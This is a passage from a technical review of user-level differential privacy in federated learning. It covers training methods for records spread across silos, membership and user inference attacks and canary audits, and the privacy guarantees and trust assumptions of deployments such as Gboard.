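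A compromise is to let each silo keep its own model, with a penalty that pulls it toward the average of all the models. With no penalty, each silo trains alone, and with a very strong one, all silos end up with nearly the same model. In tests on the road sensors, on exam scores from 139 London schools and on head movements recorded by smart glasses, the compromise clearly beat both extremes over some range of epsilon. At the strictest privacy levels, it sometimes did worse than one of them. The comparison also leaves out the privacy lost in choosing the penalty's strength, which can offset part of the gain.

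The argument depends on each person having only one record. The school data meet this condition because each student has one record at one school. The smart-glasses data don't, because each of the 38 silos is one wearer with about 700 records. A sample-level guarantee therefore hides a moment of the wearer's head movement but not their habits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest group privacy or a user-level method inside any silo where people have several records.

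People with records in several silos are harder to protect. If a patient has one record at each of two hospitals, the privacy losses add up. If each hospital guarantees ρ = 0.5, the patient's combined guarantee is ρ = 1, which raises epsilon from 5.8 to 8.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Neither hospital can calculate this total alone, because neither knows about the other's record or privacy target. The hospitals could look for shared patients with private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol for finding entries that two lists have in common, but Liu and colleagues point out that this also reduces privacy.

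### One person's records in several silos

Kato and colleagues designed ULDP-FL for this case. It gives each person one allowance for the whole federation and divides it between the silos. A round of the main algorithm, ULDP-AVG, has five steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every silo.
2. For each person u in its data, silo s trains a fresh copy of the model on that person's records alone and computes the change.
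3. The silo clips this change to length C and multiplies it by a weight w_(s,u). Each person's weights add up to 1 across all silos.
4. The silo adds up the weighted changes of all its people, then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²/|S|, where |S| is the number of silos.
5. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum over all silos, which the server scales and adds to the model.

If Ana's weights at three hospitals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her records can shift the sum by at most 0.5C + 0.3C + 0.2C = C. The noise from all the hospitals has a total variance of σ²C². Her privacy loss per round is therefore ρ = 1/(2σ²), no matter how many records she has or which hospitals hold them. Kato and colleagues used σ = 5 throughout, which gives a total of ρ = 1 over 50 rounds.

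DP-FedAvg with hospitals as clients would need much more noise for the same guarantee. Ana's records could affect every hospital's update, so she could shift the sum by up to |S| · C, and the noise would have to grow in proportion. With σ = 5, the noise in each model weight would be five times the length of the largest possible sum of updates. ULDP-AVG adds up one change per person instead of one per hospital, so with 1,000 people the noise per weight is 0.005 times the largest possible sum.

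The simplest choice is to give every silo the same weight, 1/|S|, but then a patient who has visited only one of five hospitals uses only a fifth of their allowance. Kato and colleagues get better results by setting the weight to n/N, where n is the number of the person's records in the silo and N is their total across all silos. This is difficult because a hospital shouldn't learn how often its patients go elsewhere.

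Kato and colleagues solve this with encryption. The silos agree on a random number r for Ana, which they keep hidden from the server. Each silo multiplies n, its count of her records, by r. Secure aggregation gives the server only the total, rN, where N is the number of her records across all silos. The server computes 1/(rN), encrypts it and sends it back. Each silo multiplies the encrypted number by rn and by Ana's clipped change. The r cancels out, leaving her change weighted by n/N and still encrypted, so the silo can't read it. The server decrypts only the noisy sum over all silos. The running time was practical for models with fewer than 100 parameters, but it grows in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of people. They leave networks with millions of parameters to future work.

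They tested the training method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Silos | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud, about 25,000 records | 5 | about 4,000 |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 5 | about 20,000 |
| Heart disease | 4 | under 100 |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 | under 100 |

One baseline applied DP-FedAvg directly, with silos as clients. Another capped each person's records, ran DP-SGD in every silo and used group privacy to convert the result. Ordinary federated averaging without differential privacy served as a reference.

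DP-FedAvg with silos as clients had a small epsilon but poor accuracy. The capped baseline was reasonably accurate, but its epsilon was usually very large. ULDP-AVG came close to the accuracy of the better baselines with a far smaller epsilon, although it learned more slowly than training without privacy. Weighting by record counts made it learn faster, especially with many silos and unevenly spread records per person. Sampling people at random in each round reduced epsilon further, and with 10,000 people accuracy fell only slightly. As in DP-FedAvg, this further reduction doesn't apply to the server, because the sample isn't hidden from it.

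These tests probably overstate the advantage over group privacy, because they used the loose conversion based on Rényi divergence for the capped baseline. Even so, the capped baseline was more accurate on the fraud data when there were many people with few records each, and on the digits with 10,000 people, a cap of two records gave a reasonably small epsilon. Kato and colleagues suggest that capping may be better when the dataset is large and everyone has only one or two records.

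ULDP-AVG had the most trouble when the data came from 100 people who each held at most two of the ten digits. Training on one person's records at a time produces changes that suit only that person, and with so few people, averaging doesn't cancel out the differences. In all four datasets, Kato and colleagues created artificial people by assigning records to them at random, so the tests don't show how well the method handles the way real patients move between hospitals.

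The guarantee also assumes that the silos have already matched their records and use the same identifier for each person. If one hospital lists Ana under her maiden name, ULDP-FL treats her as two people, each with an allowance of C. Her data can then shift every sum by 2C, which quadruples her ρ, just as for two devices that always join the same rounds. Matching identities across hospitals reveals information about patients before training starts, and the epsilon for training doesn't account for that disclosure.

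### Records about several people

If Alice emails Bob "I hope your recovery from surgery is going well", the message contains Bob's secret, but a dataset grouped by sender assigns it to Alice. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show that user-level privacy can fail to protect the person who most needs it. Keyboard data has the same problem, because the guarantee for Alice's phone, not Bob's, covers what she types about him. If ten friends write about his surgery, the secret is on ten clients, and ρ for those ten together can be up to a hundred times the value for one.

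Ganesh and colleagues link each email to its sender and all its recipients. They call their privacy definition *fixed-graph* privacy. Two datasets are adjacent if they have the same pattern of who wrote to whom and differ only in the content of emails involving one person. The trained model would therefore be nearly the same if someone replaced the text of every email that Bob ever sent or received. Fixed-graph privacy doesn't guarantee that the model hides the fact that Bob and Alice correspond. A stronger definition would, but existing algorithms for it don't scale to even modest models.

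DP-FedAvg can't provide fixed-graph privacy directly. If an email belongs to both Alice's data and Bob's, changing Bob's emails also changes Alice's update, so clipping each person's update to length S no longer limits Bob's total effect to S. Ganesh and colleagues instead select a set of emails in which nobody appears more than k times, and train with privacy accounting for groups of k records.

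Finding the largest set of examples that puts no one over the cap is NP-hard. Their simple method sorts the examples by how many people each involves, then goes down the list and keeps each example unless it would put someone over the cap. They tested it on the abstracts of 1.9 million scientific papers, with the papers' authors as users. With a cap of two papers per author, the method kept 370,019 abstracts, about a fifth of the total. With a cap of three, it kept 475,831. An exact solver kept only about 1.3% more.

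The greater problem is which papers the method keeps. It favours papers with few authors, and a small language model learned less from these papers than from a random selection of the same size with the same noise. The difference was at least as large as the effect of dividing epsilon by √2. Repeating some abstracts, where the cap allowed it, improved the model at every privacy level because a larger training set dilutes the noise. All these experiments used one pooled dataset. In a federated system, no single party sees all the links between people, so choosing the set would need a private protocol.

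### Separate limits for records and people

A bank may want to protect some records and some customers more strongly than others. If every record and every customer has the same epsilon, a user-level guarantee covers both. Ding, Chen and Dong (2026) point out in *Hybrid-PDP* that it may not when the limits differ. For example, a customer might have an epsilon of 2, while each of their coffee purchases has an epsilon of 1 and a large cash deposit has an epsilon of 0.1. A guarantee for the customer alone could let the deposit change the probability of a result by a factor of e², far above the deposit's own limit of e^0.1. If only the records had guarantees, thirty coffee purchases could add up to an epsilon of 30.

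The method enforces both limits by choosing a threshold τ. It discards every record whose epsilon is below τ and treats the rest as if their epsilon were exactly τ. It then drops records from each customer until the remaining epsilons add up to no more than the customer's own, and runs an ordinary sample-level mechanism on what is left. With τ = 0.1, it can keep the deposit and up to 19 purchases from the customer above, but it must add enough noise for an epsilon of 0.1. With τ = 1, the noise is ten times smaller, but only two purchases remain. Since the best threshold depends on the data, the method also chooses it privately.

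For counts, sums and maximums, Ding and colleagues report errors that were on average about 17 times smaller than those of the best alternative in each setting, and 6.6 times smaller at the median. Training a model takes many noisy steps, so it is harder than answering one such query. The method also assumes that each record belongs to one customer, so it doesn't yet cover payments between customers.

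## What do attacks and audits show?

A weak guarantee leaves room for an attack but doesn't prove that one would succeed. Researchers test this by trying to infer who took part in training, or by planting artificial clients and measuring how much the model reveals about them.

### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose an attacker scores each of Ana's texts by how much better the trained model predicts it than a similar model trained without her data. For people who took no part in training, the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For participants, they average 0.2. A single score barely helps distinguish the two groups, but if the scores vary independently, the average of k scores has a standard deviation of 1/√k. The gap between the groups is then 0.2√k standard deviations.

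A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random participant scores higher than a random outsider. Guessing gives 50%.

| Texts pooled | Gap in standard deviations | AUC | Participants caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 76% | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 92% | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 99.8% | 95% |

Sample-level privacy does not necessarily prevent this. With a noise multiplier of 5, one record can shift a noisy release by 0.2 standard deviations. The exact epsilon is about 0.84 at δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.1 from the looser zCDP conversion. This guarantee keeps each record in the first row of the table. Someone with 400 records can still end up in the last row if each record affects a separate release, and is even less protected if they all affect the same one. With the same epsilon at user level, every user stays in the first row, however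 many of their texts the attacker pools.

The best recent measurement of pooling comes from training without differential privacy. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. Their comparison model was the original run, which was identical except for the insertions. With a single new document, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. Pooling 20 documents raised the AUC to 0.990. A real attacker wouldn't have the matching run, but using a model trained on the same data in a different order still gave an AUC of 0.987.

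Repeating one document strengthens the evidence faster than adding different ones. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers up to 32 times and found that the effect on the model's predictions grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The attack began to detect most papers at between four and eight copies.

These documents came from many sources, and the coin flips made their membership independent. One person's texts share a style and subject, so an attacker may gain much less by pooling them.

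### Inferring that a person took part

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested pooling on people. Their attacker has some of a person's writing, but not the texts used in training, and can ask the fine-tuned model how probable it finds any text. For each text x, the attacker computes

log (probability under the fine-tuned model / probability under a reference model)

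and averages the results. The reference, here the same model before fine-tuning, corrects for text that any model would find easy. If the average exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person took part.

They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, on data from about half of each dataset's users and held out the other users for comparison.

| Dataset | Users | Median texts per user | AUC |
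|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, by sender | 136 | 279 | 88% |
| News articles, by website | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments, by account | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |

A simplified analysis in the paper explains much of the difference. If both models fit their data perfectly, a participant's average score is at most their share of the training data multiplied by a measure of how much their text differs from everyone else's. Enron has few senders, and emails contain names and signatures. Among millions of similar keyboard users, each person's share would be tiny.

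Pooling documents helped less than it would have if their scores were independent. On the news articles, the AUC rose from 62.0% with one document to 68.1% with fifty, whereas fifty independent scores would have given about 98%. A likely reason is that some websites are easier for the fine-tuned model whether or not it trained on them, and averaging over more articles from the same site doesn't remove that difference.

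Kandpal and colleagues found that users who repeated a short phrase were easier to detect. Adding the same ten-token phrase to every comment by an artificial Reddit user raised the attack's AUC from 56% to 65% (a token is a word or part of one). Clipping gradients had no effect on the attack. Limiting each artificial news source to five documents instead of a hundred lowered the AUC from 77% to almost 50%.

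They also trained on the Enron emails with sample-level privacy, at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Sample-level ε | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.7% | 8.8% | 11.8% | 2.77 |
| 8 | 66.7% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 2.71 |
| 32 | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 2.67 |
| No privacy | 88.1% | 4.4% | 27.9% | 2.43 |

Sample-level privacy weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it. Part of this reduction may come from the private models learning less. The apparent increase at a 1% false-alarm rate is weak evidence, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/68. If there were 68 participants, the increase from 4.4% to 8.8% is a change from three people to six.

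The experiment doesn't prove that user-level privacy would have protected the senders better in practice. With a negligible delta, even a user-level epsilon of 2 permits an AUC of up to 88%, far above the 64.7% that this attack achieved. The guarantees do differ, since only the user-level one rules out a stronger attack on a prolific sender. Measuring the difference in practice would require running the same attack on models trained each way, and nobody appears to have published such a study. Charles and colleagues and *Mind the Privacy Unit!* trained models both ways but compared how well they predict text.

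### Attacks from the server

A server that receives each client's update separately can learn more than whether the client took part. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) tried to reconstruct images typical of one target client. Their server first searches for artificial images that would produce the same update as the client's real ones. It then trains two networks against each other. The first generates images, and the second predicts whether an image is real, what it shows and whether it resembles the target client's data. The second network starts each round from the shared model plus the target client's update.

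The paper tested the attack with ten clients. In the test on handwritten digits, each client had 100 images and only the victim's digits were rotated. The attack produced rotated digits. In the test on photographs of faces, it reproduced the glasses that distinguished the victim. The paper reports no success rate, but it gives an image-quality score of 1.42 for the attack's images and 1.55 for real photographs. When the server sent the victim a separate model to isolate its data, the attack's score rose to 1.61, above the score for real photographs. A reconstruction can't resemble the victim more than the victim's own photographs do, so this score doesn't measure how much the attack revealed.

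Wang and colleagues assumed that clients send their updates unencrypted. Their attack requires the server to see an individual client's update. Secure aggregation would prevent that, but noise that the server adds later would not.

More recent attacks need less from the server. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) uses a client's gradients from a single round. It converts a candidate text to the model's internal representation and checks whether this lies in the space spanned by the gradients, without training a second language model. This is an attack on records because it reveals whether a particular text was present. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) tries to identify which vehicle sent an update from its motion sensors. It compares several classifiers at six noise levels and suggests grouping clients so that the server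 can't tell the members of a group apart.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a membership inference attack entered in a NIST challenge on federated genomics models. The attack ranked first against models without differential privacy and against models with an epsilon of 200, which is so loose a guarantee that it rules out almost no attack. The challenge also tested individual records, so the result provides little evidence about clients that hold many records.

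### How an attack can refute a guarantee

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, an attacker with a false-positive rate f can correctly identify at most a fraction e^ε · f + δ of participants. Measured rates therefore imply

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose a company claims a user-level epsilon of 1, and an attacker correctly identifies 10% of participants while wrongly flagging 1% of non-participants. If delta is negligible, epsilon must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3, so the claim is false. Auditors have only a finite number of trials, so they use confidence limits on these rates instead of the measured values. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that a lower bound on epsilon above the claimed value refutes the claim at the stated confidence.

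A failed attack does not confirm the privacy guarantee, because another attacker might examine the model's weights instead of its predictions, or test a client whose participation is easier to detect. Only a proof covers every attacker, but it applies to the algorithm as written, so an audit of the running system can still expose errors such as a missing clipping step or a predictable random seed.

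Traditional audits train the model many times, with and without a planted record or client. With enough runs and the right pair of datasets, the audit's lower bound on epsilon approaches the true value. Repeating the training is impractical when one run takes weeks on people's phones. Newer audits plant many independent *canaries* (artificial records or clients used for testing) in a single run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) summarises the history of this approach. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out that the lower bounds from these audits are valid but may stay below the true epsilon however many canaries the auditor uses.

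### Secret phrases on artificial phones

In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) planted canaries (secret phrases) in a real training run. They used DP-FedAvg to train a Spanish next-word model for Gboard over 2,000 rounds, with 20,000 devices in each. Alongside real phones, they added 189 artificial devices that carried 27 canaries between them. Each canary was five random words, such as "extranjera conciertos mercadeo cucharadas segundos".

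Each phrase appeared on 1, 4 or 16 devices, with 1, 14 or 200 copies per device, and each combination had three phrases. Ordinary public sentences filled the rest of each device's 200 training examples. The artificial devices were always available and were exempt from the usual limits on participation, so each joined about 1,150 rounds, 10 to 100 times as many as a real phone.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the final model in two ways. They gave it the first two words of a secret phrase and used an approximate search to check whether the full phrase was among the five most likely continuations. They also ranked the phrase's last three words against two million random endings, where rank 1 means that the model gave the true ending a higher probability than any of the random ones.

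| Devices with the phrase | Copies per device | Ranks of the three phrases | Phrases extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 637,000; 1.55 million; 1.6 million | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 281,000; 308,000; 1.37 million | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 |
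| 16 | 14 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 |

The model never completed a phrase that was on only one device, even when the phrase filled that device's training data. It did memorise phrases that appeared repeatedly on 16 devices. User-level privacy isn't meant to prevent such memorisation, since a keyboard model has to learn phrases that many people use.

The ranks also suggest some weaker leakage. A phrase the model had never seen would have a random rank. The chance that at least one of nine such phrases would rank 1,600th or better is below 1%, yet one of the nine single-device phrases did. An attacker who already suspected that phrase would have gained some evidence that it was in the training data, even though the model didn't reveal it unprompted.

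The clip norm was 0.8 and the noise in each weight was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a noise multiplier of 0.8 with 20,000 clients. If an observer knew which rounds a device joined, the bound on its privacy loss after 1,150 rounds would be ρ = 1,150/(2 × 0.8²), or about 900. Hiding this information wouldn't help much for a device that joined more than half of the training rounds. The artificial devices therefore had no meaningful formal protection, but the tests still found little memorisation of any one of them.

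The experiment had no comparison run without clipping and noise, so it can't show how much of this was due to them. It was also a single run with three phrases per setting. Four devices with 200 copies each produced less memorisation than four devices with 14 copies each, which may be chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't claim an epsilon for the model, because the server couldn't verify how phones came to take part.

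### Estimating epsilon from random updates

Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, replaced secret phrases with random directions. Their method works during an ordinary training run:

1. Add artificial clients, and give each one a random direction in the space of model weights.
2. Whenever an artificial client takes part, it returns an update in its own direction, at the full clip norm.
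3. After training, compute the cosine of the angle between each direction and the final model.
4. Fit a normal distribution to these cosines, compare it with the distribution for directions that took no part, and compute the epsilon that would separate the two.

The method works because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. For a model with d weights, the cosine between an unused random direction and any fixed vector is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the auditor knows what an absent client looks like without training a second model. The canaries are random updates that barely overlap with each other or with real clients' updates, so a thousand of them can act as nearly independent tests.

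In one noisy sum, if the canary has length 1 and the noise in each of the d weights has standard deviation σ, the noise vector has length about σ√d. When noise dominates the sum, adding the canary raises its cosine with the sum by about 1/(σ√d), which is 1/σ standard deviations of that cosine. This is the same separation as in the Gaussian mechanism's privacy proof. In simulations with a million weights and a true epsilon of 3.0, the average estimate was 2.96.

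Andrew and colleagues then trained a next-word model with 4.1 million weights on Stack Overflow posts from about 341,000 clients. Each client joined exactly one of 2,048 rounds. Adding 1,000 canary clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. For an attacker who sees every round's update, they used each canary's largest cosine with any of those updates.

| Noise multiplier | Proved ε | Estimated ε, every update visible | Estimated ε, final model only | 95% lower bound, final model only |
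|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 45,800 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimate of 382 exceeds the proved value of 300, but this doesn't refute the proof, because the estimate depends on fitted normal curves and isn't a lower bound. Andrew and colleagues stress that the estimate isn't an upper bound on the worst-case loss either.

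The pattern was similar on handwritten characters from 3,383 people, with five passes over the data. When the proved epsilon was 33.8, the estimated epsilon was 17.9 with every update visible and 1.20 with only the final model visible. On both datasets, the estimates rose sharply when each canary took part more often.

### Is the proof pessimistic for a released model?

On Stack Overflow, the epsilon estimates for the final model are between 50 and 150 times smaller than the proved values. A simple explanation is that a canary contributes to only one round, while the final model also contains noise from the other 2,047. If the final model were the sum of all the noisy updates, its noise would be √2,048, or about 45, times as large as in one round. The corresponding epsilons would be about 2.0, 0.95 and 0.38 for the three noise levels, close to the estimates of 1.97, 1.18 and 0.57.

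In real training, each client starts from a model that earlier clients have changed, so Ana's update might influence later clients' updates in a way that preserves or amplifies information about her. The calculation also shows that a proof for neural networks would have to rule this out. Random-direction canaries may miss the effect, because a random direction isn't particularly likely to cause it.

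Hiding the intermediate models explains only part of the gap. The proved epsilon of 30 is calculated for an attacker who knows which round the client joined. An attacker who doesn't know this must pick out a signal of 4.3 standard deviations from 2,048 rounds, where noise alone is likely to produce a maximum of about 3.5. This helps explain why the estimate was only 2.69 even with every update visible.

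Low audit estimates can be misleading. In an earlier audit, *CANIFE* (2022), a rogue client designs a training example that should produce a highly unusual update, then tries to detect that update in the round's noisy total. The method estimates epsilon for individual rounds and combines the results. Andrew and colleagues compared it with their own attack on a small image model with a proved epsilon of 34.5. *CANIFE*'s average estimate was 0.88, which was too low because their attack established an average lower bound of 1.82. Their own estimate was 6.8, which a better attack could also show to be too low.

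The choice of canary affects an audit's result even when the attacker sees the noisy release itself. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audited Private Evolution, which generates synthetic text by letting users vote for candidates that resemble their own data. The method adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts to give user-level privacy, with a proved epsilon of 1.695 in this audit. Attacks on users with natural text established lower bounds of at most 0.56 for restaurant and business reviews and 0.68 for tweets. Artificial users whose records were random strings raised the bounds to 1.11 and 1.09. A proved epsilon that looks three times too high for ordinary text can therefore be much closer to the true value for an unusual client, whom the guarantee also has to protect.

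The audits give good reason to expect much less leakage from a final model than the proved epsilon allows, at least when each client takes part rarely, but they don't justify publishing their smaller estimates as guarantees. The estimates apply only if attackers can't see the intermediate models. Andrew and colleagues give two realistic cases: training in a data centre that releases only the finished model, and training inside trusted execution environments that hide the model even from participating phones. In ordinary federated training, someone who controls several phones can collect many of the intermediate models.

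## What have deployed systems guaranteed, and whom must their users trust?

Google's Gboard is the best-documented deployment of user-level privacy in federated training. Its models had no formal guarantee in 2020, but by May 2025 every federated language model in the app had one. Almost all of these guarantees protect users from people who see the models, but not from Google's server.

### Gboard from 2020 to 2025

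In 2020, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a Spanish next-word model with DP-FedAvg, using the same procedure as in their run with planted phrases. In a live test, the model's first suggestion was correct 11.03% of the time, compared with 10.24% for the older model, which was based on counts of word sequences. They calculated that if the server drew phones uniformly from a population of known size, epsilon would be 9.86 for two million phones, 5.36 for four million and 3.27 for ten million.

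The researchers' best estimate of the total population was four million phones, which would give an epsilon of 5.36. They did not claim that guarantee because the server could sample only from the phones that happened to connect. The population was also hard to estimate because the server told phones when to reconnect to avoid overload.

DP-FTRL removed the problem because it needs only limits on how often each phone takes part, not random sampling. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, announced the first formal guarantee for a Gboard model, which was again for Spanish and had ρ = 0.81. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty models with ρ between 0.2 and 2. The table shows four of them. Next-word models suggest a word, while re-ranking models reorder the candidates as the user types.

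| Model | Rounds | MaxP | MinSep | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English, next word, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 |
| Brazilian Portuguese, next word | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |
| German, re-ranking | 1,170 | 5 | 206 | 0.89 |
| US English, next word | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 |

The German model's ρ of 0.89 corresponds to an epsilon of 9.01 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ under the PLD accounting that Xu and colleagues used. The simple conversion formula gives a looser 9.9. At an epsilon of 9.01, one phone's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 8,200, for example from one in a million to 0.8%.

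The two US English models had the same noise multiplier. The one with the smaller ρ trained for half as many rounds, and its phones waited 144 hours instead of 48 before taking part again. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but does not itself lower ρ. Both models were about as useful as the earlier model without differential privacy, although users picked the new models' suggestions 0.3% to 0.4% less often.

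*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than thirty models. The models for Brazil and for Spanish speakers in Latin America had the lowest epsilons. The Brazilian model used matrix factorisation, more than 12,000 phones per round, and a limit of two participations per phone in 2,000 rounds. Such a limit is feasible only in a large population, and Brazil had an estimated 16.6 million eligible phones. For Spain, with 4.2 million eligible phones, epsilon fell from 8.9 in 2022 to 5.37, and then to 3.42 when Google replaced the tree noise with matrix factorisation without changing the cohort size.

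McMahan and colleagues later reported more re-ranking models with BLT noise, with an epsilon of 1.234 for Brazil, 2.74 for Indonesia, 4.84 for English and 11.58 for Mexico. Better algorithms have not given every user strong protection. Xu and Zhang describe an epsilon of 1 as strong and 10 as reasonable for machine learning, and most Gboard models fall between the two.

Comparing these figures with other published guarantees takes some care, because they can be calculated differently. Xu and colleagues point out that the US Census Bureau used a ρ above 2.6, which is weaker than any of theirs. But the census figures compare datasets in which one person's record is replaced, according to Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Gboard's figures compare a phone's real updates with updates of zero, which gives a smaller number for the same noise. The list also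 gives different epsilons for Gboard, between 0.69 and 10.61, because it uses a delta of 10⁻⁵ instead of Google's 10⁻¹⁰ for the same models and noise.

### What the published figures leave out

Xu and colleagues state the limits of their guarantees in an appendix. The protected unit is a device, so a person with two phones gets weaker protection. The guarantees cover phones that follow the algorithm, including the timer. A phone that deviates from the algorithm weakens only its own protection.

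Each figure also covers a single training run. A German phone could contribute to both the next-word model (ρ = 0.48) and the re-ranking model (ρ = 0.89), for a worst-case total of ρ = 1.37, or an epsilon of about 11.5. Later versions of either model add to that. Google does not publish a total across models for one phone.

The figures leave out the privacy loss from a "modest amount" of tuning and from choosing the final model based on test results. This loss could be large in theory, because Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and clip norm with cohorts of 500 phones instead of 6,500. At the same ratio of noise to cohort size, the noise multiplier falls from 7 to 0.54, which raises ρ about 168-fold for the same participation schedule. In practice, the launched model reveals little about the tuning runs because it inherits only a few settings from them. Xu and colleagues also found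 that the best settings hardly differed between languages, so future models may not need this tuning.

### Trusting the server to add the noise

All of these guarantees assume that Google's server adds the right noise and keeps the un-noised data secret. Without secure aggregation, the server receives each phone's update, and Suliman and Leith showed that such an update can reveal typed words.

In their white paper on Gboard, Zhang and colleagues describe the safeguards. A team separate from Gboard runs the training service, which averages updates immediately, does not log them individually and gives nobody access to them. Google enforces these rules through access lists, code review and a requirement that several people approve sensitive actions. Engineers can see the model after each round, but by then it contains the noise.

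These safeguards limit what Google's employees can do, but users have to trust Google to apply them. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that a phone's owner could inspect the phone's software with substantial effort but could not verify what ran on the server. Publishing the source code, as Google did for the core of the algorithm, helps outsiders find mistakes but does not prove that the server runs that code.

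### Adding all the noise on the phone

With local differential privacy, users don't need to trust the server, but the total noise is much greater. If each of 6,500 phones adds noise with standard deviation zS, the noise in the sum has standard deviation √6,500 · zS, about 81 times what it would be if the server added the noise once.

In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, a 2018 paper from Apple, Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues suggested that local differential privacy, as usually applied, may be too strict for models with many weights. They proposed the weaker aim of preventing an attacker from reconstructing a person's data. This allows a much larger local epsilon, and they trained large image and language models with little loss of quality. But a large local epsilon no longer hides whether someone took part, so users who distrust the server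 get less than the usual user-level guarantee.

Local noise works better for simple statistics than for models. Google used it to find new words for Gboard's vocabulary. According to Ted's list, the local epsilon was 10, which corresponds to a central epsilon of 0.32 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for someone who sees only the combined result. This guarantee protected each word separately, and a user could contribute 60 words in 60 days. InfoQ's *confidential federated analytics* (2025) reports that Google has since moved this task to trusted hardware and now does it for more than 900 languages.

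### Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation

In a typical secure aggregation protocol, each pair of phones agrees on a random mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so each masked update looks random but the masks cancel in the sum. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock.

Phones therefore have to round their updates, and rounding can increase the sensitivity. After clipping to length C, each phone multiplies its update by a scale s and randomly rounds each number up or down, in a way that is correct on average. For a model with d weights and the settings Google used in production, the squared length of the rounded update, converted back to the original scale, is at most

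C² + d/(4s²) + C/s + √d/(2s²)

The second term is usually the main source of the increase. Random rounding to a grid with spacing 1/s gives each weight a variance of at most 1/(4s²), so the total for d weights is at most d/(4s²). The last two terms allow for rounding that adds more than expected. If a phone's rounded update still exceeds the bound, the phone repeats the rounding until the result fits.

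A Gboard model with a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 4.4 million weights. With a clip norm of 5 and s = 100, rounding raises the sensitivity from 5 to 11.6, so the server needs more than twice the noise for the same guarantee. With s = 1,000, the sensitivity rises only to 5.11, but each weight requires about 20 bits instead of 17 for a cohort of 6,500. Each phone also applies a random rotation to its update before rounding, which spreads the update evenly over all the weights so that no single number is likely to exceed the available range.

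Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for one US English and one Spanish model, and found training notably slower. In both cases the server still added the noise, so it saw the exact sum of thousands of updates first. (The white paper describes the English model as also having noise from the phones, but Xu and colleagues say that theirs was not a distributed mechanism.)

Users also have to trust that the other participants are real. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes that secure aggregation does not protect against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many clients. If a dishonest server invented 6,499 of the 6,500 phones in a round, it could subtract their updates from the sum and read the one real update.

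### Sharing the noise among the phones

In *distributed* differential privacy, each of n phones adds noise with standard deviation zS/√n to its update before secure aggregation. The sum then has the usual noise, with standard deviation zS, and the server never sees the sum without it.

*Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how Google used this method to train Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts how much text a user wants to select. The phones add whole-number noise after rounding, and the accuracy figures they report get the same protection. In tests, 12 bits per weight were enough to match the accuracy of models trained with noise added by the server.

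The formal guarantee was weak, with an epsilon "in the hundreds". Even an epsilon of 100 allows one user's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 2.7 × 10^43. The blog post doesn't state the unit of privacy. Hartmann and Kairouz tested the models with planted examples and found that even small amounts of noise more than halved memorisation. This result supports the method as a practical defence, but users can't rely on the epsilon to rule out a stronger attack.

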